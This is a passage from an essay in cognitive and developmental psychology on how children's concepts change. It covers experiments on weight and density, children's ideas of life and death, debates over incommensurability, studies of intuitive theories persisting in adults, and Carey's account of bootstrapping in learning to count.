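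They tested 78 children in Cambridge and Brookline, Massachusetts. Eighteen were three years old, eighteen were four, eighteen were five, twelve were six or seven, and twelve were eight or nine. Every child did the main tasks, usually over two or three sessions, and none of the tasks required measurement or arithmetic.

### Size and weight

Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder had reported that young children mix up size and weight. Some children told them that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. Smith and colleagues pointed out that a child could say this while distinguishing the two concepts, if she believed that bigger things weigh more. So they looked for simpler tasks in which that belief would not matter.

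In one task, the child held a cube and said whether it would fit into a box and touch a penny at the bottom. In another, she said whether the cube would make a foam rubber bridge collapse and squash the plastic alligator under it. Half of the cubes were either large and light, like Styrofoam, or small and heavy, like brass. Children with a single concept for size and weight should make most of their mistakes on these cubes.

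They made only 11 mistakes in 624 answers about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but the error rate was slightly lower for the awkward cubes (10 per cent) than for the others (14 per cent). More than half of the bridge mistakes involved two cubes, the light one that felt heaviest and the heavy one that felt lightest. Adults also hesitated over these two.

The children did think size was some guide to weight. When they had to choose, without lifting anything, a piece of aluminum that weighed the same as a piece of steel, many of those under eight chose one of the same size. But most preferred to lift things first if they could. When shown a ball of wax and a ball of clay, 78 per cent wanted to feel them before answering. So even three-year-olds seem to have separate concepts of size and weight and to think the two are roughly correlated. This makes the results on density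 more convincing, because it shows that the method Smith and colleagues used does not always find a fused concept.

### Steel and aluminum

To test for a concept of density, the experimenters first taught the children to sort pieces of metal into a "steel family" and an "aluminum family". The practice pieces came in pairs of equal size, so a child could learn that the steel piece in each pair was heavier. Most pieces were covered in yellow paper to hide the metal. The child then sorted ten new covered blocks, one at a time. The largest aluminum block weighed 300 grams and the smallest steel block 72 grams. The aluminum block was twelve times as big but only about four times as heavy. A child who judged heaviness for size would put both in the right family, while a child who went by weight alone would get at least one wrong.

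Next, the child held an aluminum block in one hand and a lighter steel block in the other, and had to say which was steel. Sixteen of the eighteen four-year-olds got this wrong both times. In a third task, children compared uncovered cylinders of wood, aluminum and brass, and had to say whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

The table shows how many children fell into each pattern across the three tasks.

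| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Mixture of weight and density | Density, with at most occasional slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A typical child in the middle column took size into account for some of the covered blocks and judged others by weight alone. The same child then compared brass and aluminum cylinders and said that the heavier one in a pair was made of the heavier kind of stuff, even when it was the aluminum one.

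Smith and colleagues conclude that these children had one concept with two components, heavy and heavy for its size. This is easier to imagine than a fusion of heat and temperature, because calling something heavy always involves a comparison. A heavy telephone, for example, is light for a piece of furniture. A child can treat "heavy for its size" as another such comparison, without noticing that it measures something different.

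They also found a different order of development from the one Piaget described. He thought children begin with a vague, global notion of quantity and later divide it up. In this study, the children who went only by weight were mostly the youngest. Smith and colleagues think children first have a concept of weight with no trace of density, then add heaviness for size to it, and only later separate the two.

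The children may have understood density, though, and just found it hard to allow for size. That difficulty was part of the trouble. Children with mixed patterns did better when they had recently handled a block of similar size made of the other metal. On average, such a block had come 1.8 places before an awkward block they sorted correctly and 3.1 places before one they sorted incorrectly.

But this kind of difficulty does not explain the children's answers about the cylinders. They could see which piece was brass, and they had just lifted brass and aluminum pieces of equal size, so they could have answered by remembering which metal was heavier, without estimating anything. Children under eight still did about as badly on the cylinders as on the covered pairs. Among the eight- and nine-year-olds, three-quarters judged the cylinders by density throughout, compared with a third on the covered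 pairs.

One result fits the case for a single concept less well. If children used one concept for both quantities, density should affect their judgments of weight as often as weight affects their judgments of density. But when asked which of two cylinders was heavier, only 11 of the 78 children gave answers that suggested density was interfering. Smith and colleagues reply that holding two objects makes their weights hard to ignore. They add that eight of the 11 had also confused weight with density on the density tasks, and that seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. This explanation may well be right, but they offered it after seeing the results, and it rests on a few children.

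A missing distinction can affect what someone learns from evidence. In one experiment, the experimenters put a large piece of aluminum and a small piece of steel on a balance, and the two weighed the same. An adult would conclude that steel is denser. Some children concluded instead that steel and aluminum were equally heavy kinds of stuff. Some predicted that new pieces of steel and aluminum of equal size would also balance, "because they weighed the same before". The result strongly supports the hypothesis that steel is denser, but these children apparently did not have that hypothesis.

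### Does Styrofoam weigh anything?

Adults connect weight with matter. They think a big block of wood weighs more than a small one because it contains more wood, and that every piece of the wood weighs something. Smith and colleagues interviewed 32 of the children about materials, eight from each of four age groups between four and nine, to see whether they made the same connection.

The younger children watched an experimenter cut up a paper cup and a wooden airplane, and nearly all said the pieces were still paper and wood but no longer a cup and an airplane. But many of them seemed to understand "made of" as something like "put together from". When asked whether shadows are made of some kind of stuff, as tables are, one child answered that "they are made of you and the sun". The oldest children mostly understood a material as what an object consists of all the way through.

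In a separate interview, the experimenters handed 24 children a piece of Styrofoam and asked whether it weighed a lot, a tiny bit or nothing at all. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said it weighed nothing, explaining that it didn't feel as if it weighed anything or that the stuff it was made of was light. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighed a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something.

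Most of the younger children also said that a grain of rice weighs nothing and would not make a pile of rice heavier, and 45 per cent said the same about adding a tiny piece of playdough to a larger ball. Yet all of them agreed that many grains would make the pile heavier. These answers contradict each other under the adult concept of weight, since a pile weighs as much as all its grains together. But they are close to the truth if weight is how heavy something feels, because nobody can feel the difference one grain makes.

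In another task, the experimenter took a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size, cut both in half repeatedly, and asked each time whether the clay was still heavier. Four of the eight oldest children said that it always would be, however small the pieces became. None of the four-year-olds and only one of the five-year-olds said this. Many of the others thought that the pieces would weigh the same once they were tiny enough, some because they thought neither would weigh anything.

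These answers help explain why children have trouble with density. A child who thinks that small pieces weigh nothing can't think of density as something steel has in every part of it. To such a child, "steel is heavier than aluminum" is a remark about steel objects, like "tables are heavier than balloons", and the child can understand it without a second kind of heaviness. Carey calls concepts that are connected in this way interdefined. To separate density from weight, a child needs a new concept of material, which includes the idea that every bit of a material weighs something.

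The samples are small, however. At most eight of the children who answered the Styrofoam question were over five. The evidence linking weight and matter is also mostly that the newer answers about both appear at around eight, and children improve at many unrelated things between four and nine. Smith and colleagues accept that the changes do not all happen at exactly the same time in any one child. Some evidence comes from comparing each child's answers to different questions. Sixteen children understood a material as what an object consists of, and thirteen of them justified their answers about the cut-up objects with a principle, such as that cutting doesn't affect material. Six clearly took "made of" to mean "put together from", and only one of them gave a principle. But both questions were about materials, so this does not show that the same children changed their concepts of weight and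 of matter together.

### Alive, dead and not alive

Carey makes a similar case about living things. She starts from Piaget's discovery that children under about six or seven often say that the sun, the wind, fire, cars or bicycles are alive. Psychologists call this childhood animism and have found it many times since. Piaget took these statements fairly literally. According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, he thought that young children attribute purposes and awareness to almost anything, and that they stop doing this in stages, by about twelve.

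Carey thinks the children are answering a different question from the one the adult has in mind. Before one set of interviews, she asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive. They suggested George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters, fairies, pictures and movies, but not tables or chairs. She concludes that their concept of "not alive" combines several things that adults distinguish, including being dead, being imaginary, being a picture and never having been alive. A child with this concept who calls the sun alive may mean that it is active, real and present.

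She finds further support in a 1940 study by Russell and Dennis, who brought Piaget's interview into English. They told children that a cat is alive but is dead if it gets run over, and then asked whether a car was alive or dead. This is an odd question to an adult, because a car can't die, but the children's answers looked just like those to the usual question of whether a car is alive or not alive. This is weaker evidence than the list of examples, because an adult who had to choose between "alive" and "dead" for a car would probably say "dead" too, without being confused about cars.

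More recent figures suggest some caution about age. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, a 2023 study, reports that five-year-olds correctly said that an animal was alive 93 per cent of the time and that artifacts were not alive 84 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance on two robots. Three-year-olds were right about the animal 73 per cent of the time but at chance on the artifacts. So by five, most children will say that an artifact isn't alive if asked directly, though these figures don't show whether they mean by "alive" what an adult does.

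Children's ideas about death have been studied more, partly because psychoanalysts took an interest in them. In interviews, preschoolers tend to treat death as a kind of separation. They think the dead live on somewhere else, perhaps under the ground, and may come back, as sleeping people wake up. By about ten, children describe death as a failure of the body. One told an interviewer, "When the heart stops, blood stops circulating, you stop breathing."

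According to Carey, this depends on a change in how children understand the body. Preschoolers know of few organs and give each a single job, such as the brain for thinking and the stomach for food. They think of eating as something a person does, much like playing or having a bath. By ten, children know that the body has to deliver food and air to all its parts. They need to know this before they can think of death as the breakdown of that system.

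The concept of a living thing changes at about the same time. Preschoolers think of animals as things that act and of plants as things that don't, rather like rocks. Work by the psychologist Frank Keil suggests that they find it absurd, not merely false, to say that a plant eats or has babies. By ten, they group both as living things. Carey therefore finds both of the changes she associates with incommensurability. "Not alive" splits into several concepts, and a single concept comes to cover animals and plants, which the children had treated as quite different sorts of thing.

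Carey also prints conversations with her daughter Eliza from the ages of two and a half to about three years eight months. Eliza had learned that her grandfather was dead and that she therefore could not see him or talk to him. One day she said it was funny that statues aren't alive but you can still see them. Carey explained that chairs were never alive and so can't die. Eliza was then puzzled that she could see tables and chairs, which weren't alive either. Another time, she asked how dead people go to the bathroom. When told that they don't eat or drink, she answered that they must still have to go from just before they died.

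Unlike the interviews, these conversations concern only one child. Her mother was an investigator with a theory about what such children think, and she chose which conversations to print. The conversations can't show how common the concept is, but they do show a child reasoning from it and getting stuck, which a list of yes and no answers can't show. Eliza treated her grandfather and the statue as examples of the same thing, and expected what was true of one to be true of the other. A child who had merely picked up the wrong word for "inanimate" would have had no reason to be puzzled.

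### Where is the child's phlogiston?

Critics asked Carey for a word children use that has no counterpart in adult language, as "phlogiston" has none in modern chemistry. In 1988 she admitted that she could not "produce the body required" because she knew of no such word.

She reasonably explains the lack by pointing out that children learn their words from adults, who don't teach them words for things adults don't believe in. Children attach the adults' words to the concepts they already have. She adds that Newton's physics has no such word from Einstein's point of view, yet Kuhn called those two theories incommensurable. This answers the objection, but it leaves her relying entirely on the interpretation of familiar words, where it is easier to suspect that a child simply has a false belief.

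Khalidi says an interpreter has three ways to deal with a child's strange remark. The interpreter can assume that the child has the adult concept but a false belief, as Khalidi does for "baby", or match the child's word to a different adult word, as he does in suggesting that "alive" means "active". If neither works, the interpreter can coin a new word for the child's concept.

He concedes that "dead" may need a new word, because neither "no longer living" nor "never alive" fits everything children say with it. But he denies that one new word makes two systems incommensurable. That would require new words for a whole cluster of related concepts, and a change in "dead" does not force a change in "animal" or "baby", however closely the child connects them. He thinks children occasionally gain a new concept but keep reasoning with most of their old ones, and that this makes it easier to see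 how they get from one stage to the next.

Carey answers that one has to look at many tasks together. When preschoolers give examples of things that aren't alive, they leave out tables and chairs but include monsters and fairies, which are active enough in stories. If "alive" just meant "active" to them, tables and chairs ought to be excellent examples, since hardly anything is less active. Khalidi's translation fits the remark about the sun but not these examples.

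A child might lack the concept of density, have separate concepts of weight and density, or have a single concept that covers both, and the same possibilities arise for the Florentine Experimenters' "degree of heat". Smith and colleagues argue that no single task can decide between these. A child who lacked the concept of density would never take size into account, and one who had both concepts would reliably keep them apart on some kind of task. A child's mistakes on one task are therefore weak evidence about her concepts until we know how she did on the others.

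Khalidi did not discuss weight, but his method applies to it. It works well for the youngest children, who, one might say, have the adult concept of weight and the false belief that things too light to feel have none, but have not yet acquired the concept of density. It works less well for the children with mixed patterns. If one translates their "heavier kind of stuff" as "heavier", some of their answers make no sense, and if one translates it as "denser", others don't. Khalidi coined a new word for "dead" for the same reason, so by his own standard at least one more word probably needs the same treatment, and "made of" may be another. This is closer to the local incommensurability that Kuhn described than to a child living in a different conceptual world.

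### Theories or pieces

Carey and Khalidi both assume that a child's ideas about weight or life are coherent enough to interpret as a system. The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts this. DiSessa's view, often called "knowledge in pieces", is that people's untaught ideas about the physical world are a large collection of small, loosely connected intuitions. One might be that more effort produces more effect. Different situations bring different intuitions to mind, so a student can give incompatible answers to two versions of one problem without noticing. Students then learn science mostly by sorting and connecting these intuitions, and they have no earlier theory for the new one to replace.

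Incommensurability is a relation between two systems of concepts, so if diSessa is right that children have only a loose collection of intuitions, the claim of incommensurability can't apply to them. Some of the findings about weight fit this view rather well. Whether a child allowed for size depended on what the experimenters had just taught her, which block she had just handled, and whether she was holding one object or two. One could say that "heavy" and "heavy for its size" were separate intuitions, and that the situation determined which came to mind.

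Keil (2012), in *Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that other researchers have instead cited systematic errors about mechanics, biology and psychology as evidence that everyday ideas about these subjects are coherent. Random pieces would not lead so many preschoolers to the same answer about Styrofoam, or to the same explanation for it. But a single widely shared piece, such as "if I can't feel it, it weighs nothing", might. Favoring a theory over pieces requires evidence that the same child's answers to different questions go together, and that evidence is still thin for weight and matter.

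Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, suggest another explanation for inconsistent answers. Someone who has begun to learn science may have two coherent theories and use them in different situations, which would make their answers look fragmented. Shtulman and Lombrozo recommend studying people with as little schooling in the subject as possible, since older students may have mixed the two theories.

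### Old ideas in adult minds

Andrew Shtulman and several colleagues have looked for signs that adults keep both the untaught theory and the scientific one. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half of the statements had the same answer on both theories, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and half had different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The two kinds of statement used the same phrases, so "Rocks are composed of matter" was paired with "Air is composed of matter".

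The students were less accurate and slower on the conflicting statements in all ten fields tested, although the difference in speed was too small to be reliable in two of them. The table shows six of the fields.

| Field | Correct, theories agree | Correct, theories conflict | Time, theories agree | Time, theories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 3.25 s | 3.65 s |
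| Heat | 85% | 61% | 3.59 s | 4.15 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 s | 3.70 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |

The accuracy scores are hard to interpret. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so many of these students had probably never learned the scientific view of evolution or mechanics, and their scores can't show whether an old theory survives alongside a new one. The response times are more useful, because the delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. A longer version of the study followed in 2012, with 150 undergraduates, according to Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*. It found signs of conflict for 86 per cent of the 50 concepts it covered.

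Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude that education suppresses the earlier theory but does not remove it. Some of the delays may have a more ordinary explanation. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, and nobody infers from this that they once had a theory on which penguins were not birds. "Coral is alive" may take longer to confirm than "Fish are alive" because coral is a less typical living thing. The delays occur in many fields, and for false statements as well as true ones, but typicality could still explain some of them.

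Practice does not seem to remove them. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same kind of test to 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The conflicting statements delayed the students' correct answers by an average of 0.36 seconds and the older adults' by 0.69 seconds. Older people are slower at most things, but their delay was also larger relative to their response times. Without the statements about fractions, the average delays fall to about 0.31 and 0.54 seconds.

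Ten of the older adults were science professors. They were more accurate than the others, but the conflicting statements still slowed them by 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. Shtulman and Harrington describe the three groups as similar because the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten scientists, this is weak evidence that expertise has no effect on the delay, but better evidence that expertise doesn't eliminate it. The scientists were also not experts in all ten fields. An earlier study, which tested people closer to their own subject, found that biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals.

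Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to reduce the conflict. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter and tested them on both subjects before and after. The lesson on matter explained, for example, that vapors are material even when people cannot see or feel them, and that lightning is not. Accuracy on conflicting statements about the subject taught rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds over both subjects, but it fell as much on the subject not taught, so the cause was probably practice with the test. In another experiment, 66 of 100 students saw either scientific diagrams or everyday photographs between the statements, and the rest saw only a cross. Those who saw diagrams were slightly more accurate than the others, but no faster overall. Shtulman and Young think that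 both the intuitive and the scientific answer come to mind, and that a lesson or a diagram helps people choose the right one.

People with Alzheimer's disease seem to show the old ideas more openly. Shtulman and Harrington describe work from 2008 by Zaitchik and Solomon, who asked patients what it means to be alive. The patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing, whereas healthy people of the same age tended to mention only the biological properties. When asked for examples of living things, patients nearly always named animals and rarely plants. Many judged the sun and the wind to be alive and flowers and trees not to be. They did as well as healthy people on problems about physical objects that made similar demands on memory and attention, so general confusion does not explain their answers. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found in 2007 that patients were also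 more willing than healthy elderly people to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water.

The patients may have kept the childhood theory all along, and the disease may have weakened their ability to suppress it. But they may instead have lost some of their knowledge of biology. Someone who no longer remembers much about how plants feed and grow has little to go on except that animals move and plants don't, and might give a child's answers without having stored a child's theory since childhood. Healthy comparison groups also make some of these mistakes. Shtulman and Young cite a 2017 study, whose authors include Carey and Zaitchik, in which elderly adults made them without time pressure.

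Neither the delays nor the patients' answers can show that anybody's concepts changed. A woman who moved house last month may hesitate over her new address because the old one comes to mind, though she has only changed a belief. The same delay would appear if Khalidi were right that children have the adult concept of being alive and some false beliefs about the sun. Evidence of a change in concepts has to come from the children's mixed answers about steel and aluminum, their claims that a grain of rice weighs nothing, and the things they call not alive.

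Shtulman and Harrington use the delays to argue that untaught ideas form theories rather than separate pieces. They point out that the delays affected at least four of the five concepts in every field, and that it would be odd to call a scientist's beliefs fragmented. But delays on all five concepts wouldn't show that the concepts are connected, because five separate intuitions would also slow people down. And diSessa doesn't need to say that a scientist's considered beliefs are fragmented, only that some old intuitions still come to mind.

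The adult studies do bear on the idea that a new concept replaces an old one. Shtulman and Lombrozo think that it often doesn't, and that people sometimes keep both. This is less of a problem for Carey than it may seem, because she claims that the child's concept has no role in the later theory. A person can hold that theory and still have the concept, just as Kuhn's historian can learn to read Aristotle without forgetting modern physics.

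Shtulman and Lombrozo consider several reasons why an old theory might survive, and favor the explanation that it is still useful. Many people wrongly think that a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it up further heats the room faster. They may still manage their heating well enough, perhaps better than someone who understands the device but forgets about drafts. Similarly, a person packing a suitcase can safely treat weight as how heavy things feel and ignore the weight of the air inside. If a child who learns about density still uses that older concept decades later, then she gained a new concept while keeping much of what she had, rather than simply turning one concept into another.

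## How new concepts are built

Adults can't simply explain density to a child who has a single concept of heaviness, because she will understand the explanation in terms of that concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that a similar difficulty affects all learning. If he was right, people never learn basic concepts and must be born with all of them.

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, answers a version of the argument that the philosopher Georges Rey set out. It runs roughly as follows:

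1. All learning consists of forming and testing hypotheses.
2. People can learn a new concept only by testing a hypothesis about it, which they must build from concepts they already have, using logical words such as "and", "or" and "not".
3. Nobody can build most of the concepts that single words express, such as the concept of a dog, out of other concepts.
4. So to learn the concept of a dog, people would have to test a hypothesis that already contained it.
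5. So nobody learns the concept of a dog, and it must be innate.

*Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* (Cognition and Culture) uses the word "grue" as an example. Learning it means testing the hypothesis that a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Anyone with the concepts of green, blue and a date can do this, but she only learns a short name for something she could already think. "Dog" has no such definition. A dog that has lost its bark and its tail is still a dog, so the only hypothesis that fits all dogs and nothing else seems to be that something is a dog if it is a dog.

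Fodor's conclusion would suit a Bayesian, because the boy who said that worms have short worms would have had the adult hypothesis about worms from birth and would only have needed to start using it. But the conclusion also implies that people are born with the concepts, presumably including "carburetor", for nearly every other word in the dictionary.

Carey accepts the third premise but rejects the first two. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a bird that steers by the stars when it migrates. A nestling watches the night sky turn, finds the point that stays still and remembers the stars around it. When experimenters raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later used that point as north. They had learned from evidence without comparing rival hypotheses about where north was.

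Carey admits that the bunting probably doesn't acquire a concept. A person who sees a kangaroo for the first time is a better example. She can form the concept of that kind of animal at once, and she treats almost everything she believes about it as open to correction, including her belief that it isn't a mutant raccoon. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) also argue that people can learn new basic concepts in more than one way.

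I think these cases make the first premise implausible, but they don't explain how a child learns about density. The person looking at the kangaroo already has concepts of other kinds of animal, so she knows what sort of concept she needs. A child who has never separated density from weight doesn't have similar knowledge to guide her.

### Climbing a chimney while building it

For these harder cases, Carey proposes a process called Quinian bootstrapping, after Quine, who compared doing science to climbing a chimney by pressing against its sides while still building them. The philosopher Ned Block recalled a similar experience in his first physics course. He could not match "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" to any concepts he had, but he could learn how the words were related, for example that force equals mass times acceleration.

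Carey describes the process in roughly four steps:

1. The learner memorises some new symbols and the relations between them. Carey calls these symbols placeholders.
2. The learner partly interprets some of the placeholders with concepts he or she already has.
3. The learner uses the placeholders to model something familiar, and fills in their meaning through analogies, thought experiments and extreme cases.
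4. The learner guesses that a pattern found in a few cases holds for the others.

Conditionalization may well describe how the learner tests the guess in the fourth step, but it doesn't describe the steps before that.

### Learning to count

Carey's main example is how children learn what number words mean. She thinks they start with three resources. They can keep track of up to three or four objects at once, using a separate mental symbol for each. They have a rough sense of quantity, which is good enough to tell 10 things from 20 but not 10 from 11. They also learn a language that distinguishes one thing from several, as in "a dog" and "some dogs". None of these lets a child think of exactly seven things.

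Soon after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the number words and to touch one object for each word. At first, Carey says, the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They soon learn what "one" means but take the other number words to mean something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". During this period a child may recite the list well past "five" and still be unable to hand over five toys when asked.

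Mathieu Le Corre and Carey have suggested that such a child understands "two" by storing a mental model of a pair of things. She calls a set "two" if she can match its members one to one with the model, so she doesn't need to count them. The table shows what she knows once she has learned "four".

| Word | Place in the list | What it means to her |
|---|---|---|
| "One" | First | One thing |
| "Two" | Next after "one" | Two things |
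| "Three" | Next after "two" | Three things |
| "Four" | Next after "three" | Four things |
| "Five" | Next after "four" | Some things |

When a child counts three cookies, she ends on "three", which is also the word she would use for them without counting. According to Carey, this coincidence leads her to compare the list of number words with the sets. Up to "four", each step along the list goes with one more thing in the set. She guesses that this is true of the whole list, so "five" must mean one more than four, "six" one more than five, and so on. She can now think of a set as having exactly seven things, which she could not do before.

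In Carey's account, a child who fails one test of this understanding fails the others too. For example, a child who can't fetch five toys also can't say how many there will be if someone adds one to a set of five. This suggests that the children lack a concept and are not just confused by a particular task.

Later evidence makes the change look more gradual. Carey concedes that she underestimated what children know before they master counting. Some already know that words later in the counting list stand for larger sets, although she had earlier found no sign of this. She still maintains that only children who have mastered counting understand that each word stands for exactly one more than the last.

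But in 2012 the psychologists Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out sets correctly did not know that neighboring number words differ by one. Those who knew it for small numbers often did not know it for larger ones. These children seem to have learned counting as a procedure first, then worked out what it implies a few numbers at a time. If so, Carey may be right about the placeholders and the analogy but wrong to expect children to understand the whole list at once.

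### Gaining thoughts without losing any

A child who learns to count can form thoughts she could not form before, which Carey calls a gain in expressive power. But her new concepts are commensurable with her old ones. She can still think that there are two dogs, or some dogs, and adults can report those thoughts accurately in their own terms. By contrast, no adult concept matches the single concept of heaviness that a child has before she separates weight from density.

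Carey puts fractions in the same group as counting. A child who knows only the counting numbers thinks every number has a next one. Once she understands fractions, she knows there is no next number after 2, because there are infinitely many between 2 and any larger number. She can still count, though. Fractions are also hard to learn. According to Carey, half of the American high school students who take a college entrance exam do not understand fractions and decimals.

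The difference affects whether old credences can carry over. A child who learns to count can divide her old credence that there are some cookies in the jar among the exact numbers, just as a child who learns the dog breeds can divide her credence that an animal is a dog among the breeds. A child who separates weight from density is more like a physicist who learns relativity, and may have no way to carry over her old credence that steel is heavier than aluminum.

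### Rice, dots and boxes

Carol Smith, who led the experiments with steel and aluminum, later designed lessons to help children separate weight from density. According to Carey, the lessons begin with things students can already describe, such as which objects float and how objects of different sizes can weigh the same.

One lesson uses a thought experiment to test the children's claim that a grain of rice weighs nothing. If one grain weighs 0 grams, 50 grains must weigh 50 × 0 = 0 grams, yet 50 grains plainly weigh something. The children also weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance, and find that things can have weight even when nobody can feel it.

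The argument about rice works only if the child already accepts that the weights of the grains add up to the weight of the pile. How heavy things feel need not add up this way. Arithmetic challenges her old concept because she has to decide whether weight behaves like a number.

Students then draw rows of equal boxes with dots spread evenly among them. The boxes stand for volume, the dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. The table applies this to two blocks that balance on a scale, using invented numbers.

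| Object | Boxes | Dots | Dots per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum block | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Steel block | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Half of the steel block | 1 | 6 | 6 |

In the earlier experiments, some children saw a steel block balance a larger aluminum one and concluded that steel and aluminum were equally heavy kinds of stuff. With the drawing, they can instead describe the two blocks as having the same number of dots, with the steel block's dots in fewer boxes. Cutting the steel block in half halves the number of dots but doesn't change the number per box.

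The formula "density equals weight divided by volume" is a placeholder at first. A child who has not yet separated weight from density understands "weight" as her old idea of heaviness and attaches no meaning to "density". If she understands division, she learns only that one thing equals another divided by a third. She gradually finds out what these things are by drawing boxes and comparing them with real objects. She can then see why a heavy log floats and a light coin sinks, which she had no rule for when she thought only about heaviness.

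Carey also reports that children who understand that numbers can be divided forever tend to think the same of matter, and that progress in either subject predicts progress in the other. This fits her view that children use one to understand the other, but it is weak evidence by itself, because children who do well in one school subject often do well in others.

Scientists have to invent their placeholders, whereas children get them from adults. Johannes Kepler thought that the sun makes the planets move, and called the unknown cause *vis motrix*, Latin for "moving force". He filled in the details by comparing it with light and magnetism. Newton's gravity developed from this idea, but it explains why planets curve away from a straight path, not why they move at all.

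James Clerk Maxwell used the mathematics of forces in a fluid as a model for the electric and magnetic effects that Michael Faraday had discovered. He imagined vortices with small particles between them, like idle wheels in a machine, and changed the model when it failed to match the effects. He took years to arrive at his theory of the electromagnetic field.

A follower of Fodor might reply that Kepler built his concept from old ones, since *vis motrix* just meant whatever in the sun moves the planets. Carey agrees that people often build placeholders from familiar concepts, but she thinks the later modelling gives the placeholders a meaning the original description lacked.

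### The twins who count differently

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) object in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* that a child could make the inductive leap without acquiring the concept of the natural numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who have memorised the number words up to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both girls conclude that the next word always means one more. Fran then learns to count normally, but a parent teaches Jan to start again after "nine", as if reading a clock with ten hours.

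| Cookies | Fran says | Jan says |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | "Nine" | "Nine" |
| 10 | "Ten" | "None" |
| 11 | "Eleven" | "One" |
| 21 | "Twenty-one" | "One" |

Jan follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten numbers, and after the last she returns to the first. To exclude her system, a child would have to know that the first number never comes after another one, that two different numbers never have the same next number, and that every number can be reached from the first. These are the axioms that define the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues argue that a child who knew them would already have the concept and would not need the leap.

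Real parents don't teach children to count like Jan, and one might object to the example on those grounds. Pantsar (2021), in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, gives culture an important part in explaining why children end up with the standard numbers. But Rips and colleagues had already considered that children normally learn the standard list. They reply that Fran then gets the structure of the numbers from learning how the list continues, and that the leap does not explain how she learns that. Rips (2008) returns to the twins in answering another defence, and stresses that both follow the ordinary pattern of learning.

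The objection succeeds against the claim that the leap gives children the natural numbers, and Carey no longer makes that claim. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, agrees with much of what Rips and his colleagues say and claims only that simple counting represents a limited part of the number sequence. Children realise later that there is no highest number. The objection is much weaker against the claim that children learn to think of exactly seven things, because Fran and Jan agree about every plate of cookies that can be counted with the memorised list.

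Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, thinks bootstrapping is circular even there. To use an analogy between words and sets, a child must understand it, and to understand it she must already be able to think of one number as coming after another. Countless other rules would fit the few examples she has seen. She might, for instance, take "five" as the proper name of a particular set. So Rey thinks the child must choose among hypotheses she could already express.

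Carey replies that the child only has to notice that a set of three has one more member than a set of two. This is much less than understanding a rule that generates numbers without end. She also argues that learners often jump to a conclusion without considering alternatives, citing Alex, a grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years.

Alex could name the number of objects in sets of one to six. Pepperberg taught him to name the written numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody used these names for sets of seven or eight objects when teaching him. From these lessons alone, "seven" could have meant any number above six. But when someone first showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "seven". When experimenters asked him to pick out the set of seven or eight blocks from sets of other sizes, he got 11 of 12 questions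 right.

Alex's success shows that a learner can make this sort of guess without feedback, and it persuaded Carey that bootstrapping is not unique to humans. But it does not show that he built a new concept, because he may already have been able to tell seven things from eight and have learned only which name went with which.

Rey also distinguishes having a concept from being able to use it. In his sense, a person has a concept if they could someday think with it, so bootstrapping makes concepts usable but does not create them. Carey answers that in this sense everyone has every learnable concept at birth, which nobody would dispute. For questions about belief, Carey's sense seems more useful, because people can't give a credence to a claim they can't yet think. Rey allows that learning can increase what a child can actually think.

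### Is bootstrapping a translation?

Rips and Hespos, who also asked how Carey tells a change of meaning from a change of belief, have another objection. Bootstrapping turns concepts the child already understands into new ones by some process that a brain can carry out. If psychologists could describe that process exactly, they would have a procedure for getting from the old concepts to the new. Rips and Hespos ask why that procedure would not be a translation between the two systems, which Carey says is impossible. They would rather give up the claim that the systems are incommensurable.

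Carey replies, much as Kuhn did to Davidson, that bootstrapping builds a new language rather than translating the old one into it. A child who has only the old concept of heaviness cannot say or think that steel is denser than aluminum.

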